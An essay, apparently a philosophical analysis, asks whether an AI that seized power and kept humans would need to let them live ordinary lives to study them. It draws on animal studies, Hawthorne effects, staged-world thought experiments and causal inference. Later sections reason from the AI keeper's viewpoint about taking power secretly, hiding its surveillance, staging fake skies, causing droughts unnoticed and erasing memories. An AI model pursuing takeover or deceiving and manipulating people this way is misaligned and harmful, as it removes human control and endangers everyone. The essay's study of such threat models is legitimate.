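Field studies contradicted both ideas. The zoologist Hans Kummer first studied captive hamadryas baboons in Zurich, then from 1961 studied wild ones in Ethiopia with his team. He reported that even mild quarrels took up less than one per cent of the wild baboons' social time, and that their fights never caused serious wounds. His team eventually found four levels of social structure, with stable families at the lowest, according to Times Higher Education's *Marriage and monkey business* (1996). A hamadryas family has one adult male and one or more females. Monkey Hill at first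 had about fifteen males for every female, so most males there could not have had a family.

The theory of sexual attraction failed for a different reason. Gartlan (1966), in *Ecology and Behaviour of the Vervet Monkey*, cites a review of the field data, which found that some macaques mate during only a few months of the year but stay together just as firmly during the rest. He also points out that walls, wire or bars had kept the captive groups together. Watching animals that can't leave cannot show why animals live in groups. A keeper would have the same difficulty finding out why people stay in their marriages, jobs or home towns.

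Zuckerman described Monkey Hill accurately, and later observers of other zoo colonies confirmed much of his description, but he was wrong to apply it to monkeys in general. He had also followed wild chacma baboons as a young man in South Africa (The Spectator, 1981), so comparing captive animals with wild ones does not automatically prevent this mistake.

Field researchers can be wrong too. Russell and Russell list chimpanzees among the peaceful animals, partly because Jane Goodall had watched them for over 3,000 hours and seen only one fight. In the 1970s her team saw the males of one community kill their neighbours, although researchers have argued about whether feeding the chimpanzees made them more aggressive. Even when animals are left alone, observers can miss rare events if they stop watching too soon.

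The idea of the "alpha wolf" also came from studies of captive animals. In *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs*, Mech (1999) explains that researchers usually put together wolves from various sources and let them breed. The wolves did not know one another, and they formed hierarchies with an alpha at the top and an omega at the bottom. Rudolf Schenkel, who published an influential study of captive wolves in 1947, thought that wild packs also assembled afresh every winter, so a group of strangers seemed a reasonable model of a pack. He considered only in a footnote whether a pack might be a family.

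Others went further and looked for future alphas among litters of pups, as though some wolves were born dominant. Mech replies that a wild wolf becomes an "alpha" simply by having pups. A typical pack consists of two parents and their offspring from the previous one to three years. Most of the young leave at one or two years old to find mates and start their own packs, whereas captive wolves may have to stay together for many years.

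Mech watched one pack on Ellesmere Island, in the Canadian Arctic, over thirteen summers and never saw a contest for dominance. He did see wolves submit to one another, usually by crouching and licking at the other's mouth. In the summer of 1993, when the pack had two parents and three yearlings, he recorded 31 submissions, 27 of them to a parent. Dominant wolves also had limited power over those that submitted. In 1998, when the breeding pair had no offspring with them, the female crouched to her mate and then kept a bone from him for an hour, although he tried repeatedly to take it.

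Mech compares studying captive wolves to drawing conclusions about human families from people in refugee camps. The comparison is apt, although his own figures come from a single pack in summer. A few large packs have several breeding females, and *Leadership Behavior in Relation to Dominance* reports that the dominant female tightly constrains the others in some of them. Mech would accept the word "alpha" for packs with several litters.

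Mech did not leave his wolves undisturbed either. He accustomed them to his presence, sometimes sat a metre away, and threw them dead hares to see which wolf would get the meat. His observations could still correct the older research because the wolves lived in an ordinary family, and his presence did not change that. For this question, it mattered much more that the pack was representative than that it was undisturbed.

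### Mice and rats

Captivity can also change the body. Most laboratory mice live in filtered cages with sterilised food, water and bedding to keep out specific germs. These conditions make experiments easier to repeat, but they leave adult mice with immune systems that resemble those of newborn babies.

Laboratory mice differ from pet-shop mice in their CD8+ T cells, white blood cells that kill infected cells. A T cell is naive until it meets the germ or other target it recognises. *Leveraging mice with diverse microbial exposures for advances in osteoimmunology* reports that in laboratory mice about 70 per cent of these cells are naive and about 5 per cent have already responded to a target. In pet-shop mice the figures are about 19 and 47 per cent, much closer to those in adult humans. The paper also discusses work by Beura and colleagues, who found extensive changes in many other kinds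 of immune cells. *Improving reproducibility and translational potential of mouse models* (2025) reports that some of the T cells that remain in tissues after an infection were missing from laboratory mice but easy to find in wild and pet-shop mice.

Keeping laboratory mice clean has misled people who test vaccines. *Caught in a trap* (Coughlan, 2021) discusses an experiment in which Fiege and colleagues exposed laboratory mice to germs from pet-shop mice and then vaccinated them against influenza. These mice produced a weaker antibody response than clean ones, and their gene activity looked more like that of vaccinated humans. Someone who had tested only clean mice would have expected too much of the vaccine.

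Pet-shop mice also have different genes, which could explain some of the contrast. *High-dimensional single cell mass cytometry analysis of the murine hematopoietic system* describes this as very unlikely but impossible to exclude. Experiments with shared housing are more convincing because the laboratory mice's genes stayed the same. When researchers housed inbred laboratory mice with pet-shop mice, or only gave them the pet-shop mice's dirty bedding, their immune systems became more like those of pet-shop mice.

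If humans are similar to mice, a keeper that protected them from every infection would get misleading data about their immune systems. But pet-shop mice live in cages too, and the mice needed exposure to germs to become representative, which didn't require setting them free.

Rat Park is a less certain case. In the late 1970s, Bruce Alexander and his colleagues at Simon Fraser University kept some rats alone in small cages and others in a mixed-sex group in a large enclosure, Rat Park. Both groups could drink plain water or a sweetened morphine solution. The isolated rats drank much more of the morphine. Alexander concluded that earlier experiments had made drugs look irresistible because their rats had no company and nothing else to do.

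Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. At least one, in the 1990s, failed to find the difference, which its author suggested might be due to genetic differences between the rats. Other researchers found that isolation affects how much heroin rats take, but that rats can want it without being isolated. The original experiment also changed several things at once, including space, company and the chance to mate, so it could not show which of them mattered. Solitary cages plausibly distort research on addiction, but Rat Park is much weaker evidence about captivity than the wolves or the mice.

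### When artificial conditions do little harm

Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments in his 1983 paper "In Defense of External Invalidity". He pointed out that many experimenters wanted to know whether something can happen at all, or whether a theory makes correct predictions, and never intended to describe ordinary life.

One of his examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant rhesus monkeys. Harlow took the infants from their mothers and gave them two artificial ones, one made of bare wire and one covered in cloth. The infants clung to the cloth mother even when only the wire one supplied milk. No wild monkey has a cloth mother, but the result still contradicts the theory that infants love their mothers only for the food, because that theory implied that the infants in Harlow's laboratory would prefer the mother that fed them.

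Mook's argument also makes Monkey Hill more useful than it first appears. Russell and Russell conclude from zoo and field studies that all monkeys are peaceful in some conditions and violently aggressive in others, and Zuckerman's colony supplied half of that comparison. A keeper that wanted to know how humans behave when crowded together with too few partners could find out by keeping them that way, and its interest in the truth would give it no reason to stop.

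Psychologists have also tested directly how well laboratory results about humans hold elsewhere. In 1999, Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman compared the average effect sizes found in the laboratory and in the field for 38 topics that had been studied in both settings. The correlation between the laboratory and field averages was about 0.73, so the laboratory results accounted for about half (0.73² ≈ 0.53) of the variation in the field results.

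Gregory Mitchell repeated the exercise in 2012 with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. He found a correlation of about 0.64 between laboratory and field results. It was about 0.89 in the psychology of work and organisations, but only about 0.53 in social psychology. Effects from social psychology laboratories were also the most likely to change direction in the field. For example, something that made people more helpful in the laboratory might make them less helpful outside it. Large effects held up better in the field than small ones.

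These figures are evidence against the strong form of premise 3, because they show that psychologists often learn something true about ordinary life from people in artificial situations. But a high correlation does not mean that effects are equally large in the laboratory and the field. If every effect were exactly half as large in the field, the correlation would still be 1. The comparisons also cover only topics that psychologists could study in both places, which probably leaves out much of what happens over years or between large groups.

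The subjects in these laboratories were also ordinary people who spent an hour or so in an odd room and then went home. Their habits, friendships and expectations had formed outside it. A person who had lived in the room since birth would be more like Harlow's monkeys. The meta-analyses therefore suggest that a keeper could run short experiments on people who otherwise led representative lives, but they provide very little evidence about people who had never had such lives.

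Together with the animal cases, this gives a rough idea of when a keeper would need representative conditions. It would need them to learn how often people do something, how strongly ordinary circumstances affect them, or how their families and institutions work. It would not need them to find out whether humans can do something, to refute a theory that is supposed to hold everywhere, or to learn facts that captivity does not change, such as blood groups. As the mice show, though, the keeper could not assume that captivity left a fact unchanged just because it was about the body.

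### Whether a better enclosure would be enough

If Thorndike was right to ask for concrete faults, a keeper could try to correct those faults while keeping people captive. A valid study needs only the features of natural life that affect the behaviour being studied, so someone who studies how people read does not have to let them go sailing.

There is good evidence that this works for some questions. Researchers observed a colony of hamadryas baboons, the species from Monkey Hill, at Madrid Zoo for thirty years. *Male Takeovers Are Reproductively Costly to Females in Hamadryas Baboons* describes how they recognised every individual, up to 340 over the years, and recorded which females lived with which male. The colony formed units of one male and several females, as hamadryas baboons do in Ethiopia, so confinement alone does not prevent baboons from forming ordinary families.

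Russell and Russell relate that Harlow and his wife Margaret got a similar result when they let baby rhesus monkeys play together in a playroom for twenty minutes a day. The monkeys made friends, learned to dodge, and later formed a hierarchy without serious injuries. Monkeys that had grown up in total isolation fought long and fiercely when they met, and never settled into a stable order. The monkeys that had played together apparently did not need a forest to live together peacefully, since neither group had one.

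Immunologists have been working to make the living conditions of laboratory mice more natural. *Rewilding catalyzes maturation of the humoral immune system* (2025) describes releasing laboratory mice into a semi-natural outdoor enclosure. *Soil-derived microbiota induces T regulatory cells and protect against mouse colitis* (2026) argues that large outdoor enclosures are hard to replicate, and proposes a cheaper method that exposes mice to microbes from the environment. A keeper could do the same with humans, starting with open country and then removing whatever turned out not to matter.

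The AI would first have to know which natural conditions mattered, and immunologists' work with mice suggests that this would be difficult. *Comparison of naturalization mouse model setups uncover distinct effects on intestinal mucosa* (2025) finds that different ways of making mice more natural affect the gut differently, so a change that corrects one measurement may leave another wrong. Standardising the cages does not solve the problem either. According to *A Model System for Feralizing Laboratory Mice in Large Farmyard-Like Pens*, animal facilities differ so much in their microbes that standardising mice may have replaced natural variation with artificial variation between laboratories.

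Researchers also discovered these faults by comparing captive animals with others. Without wild wolves, Mech could not have shown that captive packs were odd, and a biologist who knew only captive wolves might have kept breeding them in better enclosures while still putting strangers together. A keeper would likewise need to check its results against people outside the enclosure or good records of how people lived before it took over, though records would cover only what somebody had thought to write down or film. The keeper therefore has a reason to leave at least some people in representative conditions until it has checked the enclosure, though perhaps not for much longer after that.

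Many features probably matter for human social life. Barker's behaviour settings depend on many people doing their parts, and people also act on what they expect to happen later. They save for a house, avoid offending a future employer, or put up with a bad job because it will end in June. To study such behaviour, a keeper would have to let people make these choices and live with the results, so their lives would have to be self-directed to some extent as well as representative.

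The humans would also have to be able to leave their groups. Young wolves leave their parents' pack, so a captive pack that cannot break up shows how wolves behave when they are forced to stay together. Humans leave their families, employers and countries, and people often treat others better when those others can leave. An enclosure that allowed this would need other places where strangers lived, and the keeper would have to let people choose which places to try.

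## How being watched changes behaviour, and whether observation can be hidden

Even an enclosure with the right shops, strangers and exits would give the keeper misleading data if the people inside behaved differently because an AI was watching. Suppose the keeper wants to know how neighbours settle quarrels about noise. If they can see its cameras, they may shout less than usual. They may also make up because they think the keeper wants them to. And if the keeper has given everyone a house with thick walls, it may have prevented the quarrels it wants to study.

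The restraint and the wish to please are observer effects, because they depend on people knowing that the keeper is there. The thick walls would change the neighbours' behaviour even if the neighbours didn't know who built them. A keeper could avoid observer effects by hiding, but hiding would not remove the effects of anything it supplied.

### The lights at Hawthorne

The Hawthorne effect, the most famous observer effect, is named after the Hawthorne Works, a factory near Chicago that made telephone equipment. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils of wire, to see whether better light made them work faster. In the usual account, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lamps, because the women were responding to the attention. Social scientists repeated this story for decades, although nobody had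 formally analysed the data, which most experts thought no longer existed.

Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, tracked down the data from the lighting experiments and concluded that the supposedly remarkable patterns were "entirely fictional". The engineers always changed the lamps on a Monday, and output rose sharply on those days. But Levitt and List found the same rise on Mondays when the lamps hadn't been changed, because the women produced very little on Saturdays. In the second year the engineers experimented in only one of the three rooms, but output also rose in the other two.

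The records do contain hints of a smaller effect. Output was 3 to 4 per cent higher during the experiments, though this difference disappeared in a stricter comparison within the same room and month. Levitt and List also compared lamplight with daylight. The women knew that the engineers controlled the lamps but not the sun, so if they were reacting to the engineers, changes in lamplight should have affected them more than changes in daylight. The data weakly support this, but a typical change in lamplight (one standard deviation) raised output by less than one per cent.

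### Subjects who want to help

In 1962 the psychiatrist Martin Orne coined the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that people in an experiment use to guess what the experimenter expects. He had been looking for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. He gave them 2,000 sheets of additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working until he returned. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, while they were still working. When he also told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, they still carried on for hours, and many decided that the task must be a test of endurance.

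Orne studied volunteers, who could have walked out. People who depended on an AI for food and housing would have much stronger reasons to please it, and those who hated it might try to mislead it. Both claims are inferences, since Orne did not study people in that position.

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure whether taking part in research changes behaviour, all but one of them in the health sciences. Twelve found at least some statistically significant evidence that it does. The 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave a pooled odds ratio of 1.17 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). If half of a hospital's doctors would wash their hands when unobserved, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 54 per cent when they were observed.

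The odds ratio was 1.21 in the eight studies where people were observed or knew they were being studied, and 1.07 in the six where they only answered questions. It was 1.06 in the five randomised trials, which is compatible with no effect. Only two studies found effects that lasted longer than six months. The results differed so much that McCambridge and colleagues doubt there is a single Hawthorne effect. How much people change seems to depend on what they are doing and who is watching.

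A question can also change someone who has no wish to please anybody. A patient who fills in a questionnaire about a cancer test may think for the first time about having the test. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne proposed the broader term in the title of their paper, *Research participation effects* (2014), to connect such problems. A keeper could avoid this effect by never asking questions, but then it could learn people's opinions only by overhearing them.

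These effects are mostly small, but the observers in these studies had little power over the people they observed. People might react much more strongly to an AI that could starve them.

### Wikipedia readers and the NSA

A better comparison might be a powerful observer that nobody can see. In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting internet communications on a huge scale. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, asked whether people then became more cautious about what they read. He counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014.

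The average fell from about 2.78 million views a month before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards. To separate a sudden drop from a gradual trend, Penney fitted the equation

views = starting level + (trend × months since the start) + sudden change in June 2013 + (change in trend × months since June 2013)

In Penney's first model, views suddenly fell by 995,085, about a third of the total for May. The trend did not change significantly in that model, but he concluded from his whole analysis that there were also long-term effects.

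The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the study as careful, but notes that it counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to their phones. It also mentions an earlier study that found a drop of only 5 per cent in Google searches for sensitive terms.

The statistician Alan Salzberg raised more serious objections on behalf of the US Department of Justice, after Penney had given evidence in a lawsuit that Wikipedia's parent foundation brought against the NSA. In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he points out that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the revelations. The bombing of the Boston Marathon that April may explain the peak. Penney's model allows only one break, in June, so changes that started earlier can look like effects of the revelations. Adding together the views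 of all 48 articles also hides large differences between them. Salzberg found no long-term decline in data up to 2018.

Salzberg was working for the defendant, but anyone can check the April peak in Penney's own graphs. The study is weak evidence for a drop of a third, and weaker evidence for a lasting change. Some readers probably did avoid these articles for a while. If so, they reacted without seeing a camera or knowing whether anyone was looking at their browsing. This suggests that an AI keeping humans would have to hide more than its cameras, because people who knew that it ruled them would assume it could be watching anywhere.

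### The food at Gombe

Biologists can change how chimpanzees behave, even though chimpanzees do not try to guess what a biologist expects. Critics of Jane Goodall's team blamed the killings among chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, on the food the team gave them, which had brought many chimpanzees to one place and given them something to fight over. Others thought that chimpanzees kill because killing wins them territory, food or mates.

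In 2014 Michael Wilson and his colleagues tested both explanations with records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four of bonobos, collected over five decades. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees in 15 of the communities. Observers had seen only 58 of these, and the researchers inferred or suspected the rest from evidence such as mutilated bodies and disappearances. They measured human impact by whether people had fed a community, how large its range was, and how much people had disturbed or deforested it, IFLScience reported. None of these measures explained why some communities killed more than others. Two thirds of the killings were attacks on other communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered their victims eight to one.

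Later work supports the explanation that chimpanzees kill because they benefit from it. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (2022) reports that killings usually increase with the number of adult males and population density. At Ngogo, in Uganda, one community killed many of its neighbours and took over some of their land. Afterwards its females had more infants and more of them survived, according to *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025).

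Wilson's team showed that chimpanzees kill each other even when people don't feed them, which was the main point in dispute. They could not show that food made no difference at Gombe, because nobody can observe the same community in the same years without the food. Their result also depended on having many communities to compare. In a study of captive apes, *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (2026), two of the three most aggressive groups were bonobos and one was chimpanzees, and the same was true of the three least aggressive. Someone who had watched only one or two of those groups could have concluded that either species was the more aggressive.

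A keeper that had taken over the farms and power stations would supply people with almost everything. It could learn how those supplies affected them only by varying the supplies between many communities. It could also harm people without meaning to. The team at Gombe stopped feeding the chimpanzees because of the risk of infecting them with human diseases, according to ASU News' *Study finds lethal aggression is natural in chimpanzees*.

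### From observer effects to ordinary lives

Observer effects suggest an argument that a keeper would have to give people lives that seem ordinary. People behave differently when they know that someone is watching, so a keeper that wants to see their usual behaviour has to hide. It can hide only if the world seems ordinary to the people in it. None of the researchers discussed so far had an AI keeper in mind, so every step that mentions one is an inference.

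The conclusion is weaker than it appears, because what seems ordinary depends on what people are used to. Someone who remembers 2020 would notice if food came out of a hatch and the sky was a painted ceiling, but their great-grandchildren, born under that ceiling, would not find this odd. The keeper would only have to keep conditions consistent to stay hidden from them.

A life can also seem ordinary without being natural in any of the three senses. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man grows up in a seaside town without knowing that it is a television studio and that everyone he knows is an actor. The producers choose his friends and his wife, and frighten him out of travelling. His life seems ordinary to him, but the producers disturb it constantly, he directs little of it, and hardly anyone else has lived like that.

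A hidden keeper could interfere more freely than a visible one, as long as people blamed something else. The women at Hawthorne knew who controlled the lamps, but farmers who lost a harvest to drought would not suspect an experimenter. The keeper could therefore cause the drought and still see how farmers react to bad weather.

### Open observation and its remedies

The argument also assumes that hiding is the keeper's best way to deal with observer effects. An alternative is habituation, the gradual loss of a reaction to something that keeps happening without consequences. Mech's wolves got used to a man sitting a metre away, and few of the effects that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed outlasted six months. If a keeper watched people openly for years and never acted on what it saw, they might eventually behave fairly normally. The keeper would then have nothing to disguise, and so no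 reason to make the world look ordinary.

Habituation would fail as soon as the keeper acted on what it had seen. If it punished a thief it had caught on camera, other thieves would remember the cameras. People can also stop feeling nervous about being watched without returning to their old habits. They might stop keeping diaries, or plan affairs and rebellions by passing notes in the dark, and after ten years this would feel normal. Habituation would therefore help most with behaviour that people do not mind others seeing.

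A keeper could also try to correct its data for the effect of being watched. Suppose it watches one group openly and another secretly, and finds that 10 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second drop litter. It could then double the figure for littering wherever it watches openly. But the same factor would probably be wrong for theft or prayer, because the size of the effect depends on the behaviour. The keeper would need a secret comparison for each behaviour it studied, and would then have little need for the open data.

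Comparing two groups does not help if both have changed. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of posters and leaflets that encouraged patients to get vaccinated against influenza. Vaccination rose in both groups, while public health data indicated a decrease. Berkhout and colleagues wondered whether the trial itself had caused the rise, and they had reason to ask only because they had figures from outside it. An AI that openly watched all of humanity would have no outside figures.

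### Zoos and staged worlds

The zoo hypothesis, one answer to the Fermi paradox, describes what complete secrecy might look like. In 1973 the radio astronomer John Ball suggested that intelligent aliens know about us but have set the Earth aside as a kind of zoo or wilderness reserve. In a perfect zoo, he thought, the animals would not interact with their keepers or even know that they had any.

The zoo hypothesis is not evidence that anyone is watching, because the sky could be silent either way. As a thought experiment, though, it shows how little secrecy would protect the people being watched. If Ball was right, the Black Death and both world wars happened inside a well-run reserve. The keepers could have prevented them only by risking discovery, so staying hidden would have been a reason to let them happen.

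Ball's aliens could hide more easily than an AI could. They could stay far away from a species that had never met them, whereas humans would have built the AI and might well notice that it had taken power. To hide after that, it would need people who did not know what had happened and lived where they could not find out.

The post *AI Needs Us?* argues that an AI would preserve humans because it could not model them perfectly. One commenter imagines how an AI might do this with "physical simulations", in which real people live on a real planet but the sky is fake beyond some distance. There might be thousands of such planets. The commenter also expects that even an AI with good simulations would need the originals to check them against.

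The comment does not explain how the AI would keep up the deception, which would become harder as the inhabitants learned more science. A fake sky might convince farmers, but people with our technology send probes to other planets and listen for their signals, so the AI would have to fake every signal. It could avoid much of this work by staging an earlier century. The inhabitants' lives might then be representative of the year 1300, with no antibiotics and a high chance of losing a child. Alternatively, it could stage the present and secretly make every space programme fail, but then it would learn little about how humans do science.

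### When the subjects find out

A staged world is useful to the keeper only while the people in it believe it is real. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene considers a similar problem for people who might be living in a computer simulation. He imagines researchers who run many simulated histories with slightly different starting conditions and look for trends, to learn what caused the First World War. If the people in one of these histories discover that they are simulated, and this changes the course of events, their history is no longer good evidence about the war. The researchers might then switch off that simulation.

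Greene therefore warns physicists against experiments to test whether our universe is a simulation. He compares them to playing Russian roulette to find out whether a gun is loaded. If nothing happens, the physicists have learned very little, and if they find proof, the simulation may end. He makes one exception, for a simulation meant to show how people react to the discovery.

His argument carries over fairly well to living people, although he does not apply it to them. Suppose a keeper stages a town in which everyone thinks it is 1995, to learn how people vote when no AI governs them. A surveyor then drills through the artificial sky, and within months every candidate is promising to get everyone out. The election no longer shows what the keeper wanted to learn. Unless the keeper also wants to know how people behave after such a discovery, it has no further reason to keep the town.

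The keeper might prefer to make everyone forget. Greene thinks that large changes to a simulation, such as adjusting people's psychology so that they don't want to build simulations of their own, could make it irrelevant to the question the researchers are studying. Erasing the memory of one winter is a much smaller change, but the keeper would also have to fill in the hole, burn the newspapers and explain why the surveyor has a half-finished report that he can't remember writing. It would also need to make sure that the treatment had changed nothing else, such as how much people trust one another. It could check this only by comparing them with people it had not treated, who would either know about the keeper or come from another staged town.

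Mere suspicion of being watched would probably do no harm. *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, argues that simulators would expect their subjects to wonder about simulation, since every civilisation probably goes through this stage. Panicking about it would make no more sense than panicking when the subjects developed science or religion. The same applies to a keeper and its zoo. People carried on as usual after Ball published his zoo hypothesis.

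Other philosophers have replied to Greene that even proof of living in a simulation might do little to change people's behaviour. They argue that a young person who wanted to become a social worker would have no reason to study simulations instead, and that many religious people already believe someone made the world. This is plausible for behaviour such as marrying or returning a lost wallet, but much less so for elections or physics.

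The need for secrecy is a weak reason to expect that the AI would let people live ordinary lives. If people who learned that an AI was keeping them would go on behaving as before, it would not need to hide, so secrecy would give it no reason to make their world seem ordinary. If they would behave very differently, it would have to hide, but their safety would then depend on never finding out, and they could not know that they ought to stop looking.

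However, the people in Greene's example discover simulators who have never shown themselves or asked for anything. People would presumably change their plans far more if they learned that an AI had defeated humanity and could decide whether they ate.

### The baseline problem

Suppose an AI takes power openly and then starts to study how people save for old age. Before the takeover, people saved because they expected to need the money in forty years. Now they do not know whether money, jobs or old age will exist in forty years, so many stop saving. The AI could watch them in their homes with perfect cameras for another century and still not learn how they used to save, so it would have no baseline for comparison.

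Getting used to the AI would not return people to their earlier behaviour. They might well stop thinking about it every day, but by then they would have raised children who never expected to run their own country, and perhaps closed the law schools. Their behaviour would be unselfconscious, but typical only of people under AI rule. The AI could not use a control group either, because everyone would know about the AI's rule. Penney had the same difficulty on a much smaller scale, since NSA surveillance potentially affected everyone online. He had well over a year of data from before the revelations, but statisticians could still disagree about what the revelations had changed.

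The loss matters mainly for behaviour that depends on what people believe about their future or about who is in charge, which includes much of politics, business, religion and family life. Babies would presumably learn to walk at the same age under an AI. The loss also wouldn't matter to a keeper that wanted to know how humans live under its rule, since it would have the right subjects.

An AI that cared about these things would have good reason to study people before it took power, and to save existing records. It might also try to take power secretly. People who did not know about the takeover would still provide a baseline, and the AI would not need to build a fake sky. But it would have to leave them in control of most of what they could see, including their land, factories and governments, and it could use only what they would not miss.

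If the AI had already revealed itself, it could look for people who had not heard, perhaps in a remote forest village. Watching them could show it how people in that village lived without an AI, but not how accountants in Osaka did. To learn that, it would have to raise people who had never heard of the takeover. Human parents would either have to lie to the children every day or have their own memories altered. If machines raised the children instead, the unusual upbringing could change the behaviour the AI wanted to study.

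## When experiments teach more than undisturbed lives

Suppose the keeper solves the baseline problem. It has a city whose inhabitants have never heard of it, live much as people did in 2020, and behave as they would without its hidden cameras. The keeper still has only observational data about them, which is often not enough to establish what causes what, and better cameras would only partly solve this problem. For many questions, these people are therefore less informative than humans can be. This is the main reason to doubt premise 3, which implies that no humans could be more informative.

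### Three levels of questions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, with examples in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018).

The lowest level is association, where someone asks what they can infer about one thing from seeing another. A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a shop can learn this from its receipts. Statisticians write P(y | x) for the probability of y among cases where x occurs.

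The second level is intervention, where someone asks what will happen if they do something. A shop cannot learn from its receipts alone what will happen if it doubles its prices. Prices may have doubled before, but probably for a reason that also affected the customers, such as a shortage. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when somebody sets x.

The third level is the counterfactual, which asks what would have happened if things had gone differently. For example, Joe left college after two years and wonders what his salary would be if he had finished. An experiment on other students could show how much finishing college raises salaries on average, but nobody can go back and have Joe finish to see what he would have earned.

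Pearl argues that passive observation alone cannot answer questions about interventions, "regardless of how big the data". In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that, in almost every causal system, data from one level of Pearl's hierarchy cannot answer every question at the next. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses the hierarchy and describes its levels as seeing, doing and imagining.

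### Living alone and dying early

An AI that only watched people could draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose it watches 1,000 people for ten years, of whom 500 are frail and 500 are robust. Among the frail, 400 live alone, compared with 100 of the robust. Over the ten years, 40 per cent of the frail and 10 per cent of the robust die, and living alone affects neither rate.

| | Living alone | Living with others |
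|---|---|---|
| Frail | 400 people, 160 deaths | 100 people, 40 deaths |
| Robust | 100 people, 10 deaths | 400 people, 40 deaths |
| All | 500 people, 170 deaths (34%) | 500 people, 80 deaths (16%) |

People who live alone die more than twice as often as the rest, but a keeper couldn't tell from the table alone whether solitude kills, because there are at least two explanations. Frail people may often live alone because they are old and have outlived their partners, in which case solitude does nothing. Alternatively, people who live alone may often become frail because nobody makes them eat properly. Solitude would then raise the share of people who are frail from one fifth to four fifths, and deaths from 16 to 34 per cent.

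Both explanations fit every number in the table. If the keeper watched a million more people, it would only know the same percentages more precisely.

An experiment in which the keeper draws lots to decide who lives alone would settle the matter. If frailty comes before solitude, each group of 500 will contain about 250 frail and 250 robust people, and about 125 people, or 25 per cent, will die in each group. If solitude causes frailty, the death rates will again be 34 and 16 per cent.

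Researchers face this problem with real people. *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health* combined ordinary comparisons, comparisons between siblings, and a method that uses genetic differences. The results suggest that loneliness and isolation harm mental health. They provide no evidence of effects on specific physical illnesses, but can't rule them out. Its largest analysis of the UK Biobank, a collection of health data, covered more than 400,000 people.

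### Whether recording everything would be enough

A defender of premise 3 could reply that a superintelligence would not be so careless. If it recorded everyone's frailty, it could compare frail people with frail people and robust with robust. It would then see that solitude makes no difference within either group. Pearl gives the general formula for this adjustment:

P(death | do(alone)) = Σ P(death | alone, frailty) × P(frailty)

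Half of the population is frail and half is robust, so the sum over the two groups is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 25 per cent. The calculation for living with others also gives 25 per cent, which is what the experiment would show if frailty came first.

But if solitude causes frailty, the same adjustment hides a real effect. The keeper has to know which came first before it can decide whether to adjust. It can't learn that from the table, but it often could from its films. If a man could barely climb the stairs in March and his wife moved out in June, her leaving did not make him frail. A keeper with complete films of everyone would therefore be much better off than a sociologist with one survey.

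Human researchers have tested how well adjustment works by trying to reproduce experimental results without the random assignment. Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with a job-training programme and sharply criticised the methods then available. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) is more favourable, after nearly four decades of progress. Such methods sometimes match the experimental results, and researchers now have better tools to judge when they will.

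The record in medicine is similar. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* covers 29 reviews that compared observational studies of drugs with randomised trials. On average the two agreed fairly well, with a median ratio of 0.92 between their estimates. But 43.2 per cent of the differences were what the paper calls extreme, and in 17.6 per cent the estimates pointed in opposite directions and the difference was statistically significant. Some of these studies involved different patients or doses, so inadequate adjustment does not explain every disagreement. A keeper that relied on observational studies could be about right on average and still be badly wrong about a particular drug.

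The closest human equivalent to a keeper that records everything may be Facebook. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 advertising experiments there, with more than 5,000 recorded features for each user. They also estimated each advertisement's effect by comparing users who had seen it with similar users who had not. In the experiments, the median advertisement raised early responses such as page views by 29 per cent and late ones such as purchases by 5 per cent. The better of their two methods for comparing similar users gave 83 and 24 per cent. Facebook shows advertisements to the people most likely to respond, and the recorded features were not enough to correct for this.

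Gordon and his co-authors blame the data more than the methods. Facebook did not keep the details of the automatic auctions that decided who saw which advertisement. This partly supports the defender, because a keeper could store more. But when people make the decisions, the missing details are often private thoughts. A keeper that could not read minds would not know why one widow moved in with her daughter and another in the same position stayed where she was.

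Recording more about people also makes it harder to find comparable ones. Suppose the keeper learns that Mr Berg lives alone because of his temper, an inheritance and a quarrel. To learn from observation how living alone affects him, it needs someone who shares all of these but lives with other people. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) notes that recording more makes it more plausible that the researcher has missed no confounder, but less plausible that comparable people exist in both groups. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that this is because more information makes it easier to predict who will be in which group. If the keeper could predict with certainty who would live alone, nobody comparable would live with others.

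The keeper could ignore Mr Berg's snoring if it knew that snoring had no effect on how long people live. But that is a causal claim too, and the keeper would have to learn whether it is true.

Adjustment also works only for conditions in which some people already live. No amount of film from 2020 would show how people would behave if they lived to 300, or if nobody could lie. A keeper that wanted to know would have to create these conditions or understand humans well enough to calculate the answer.

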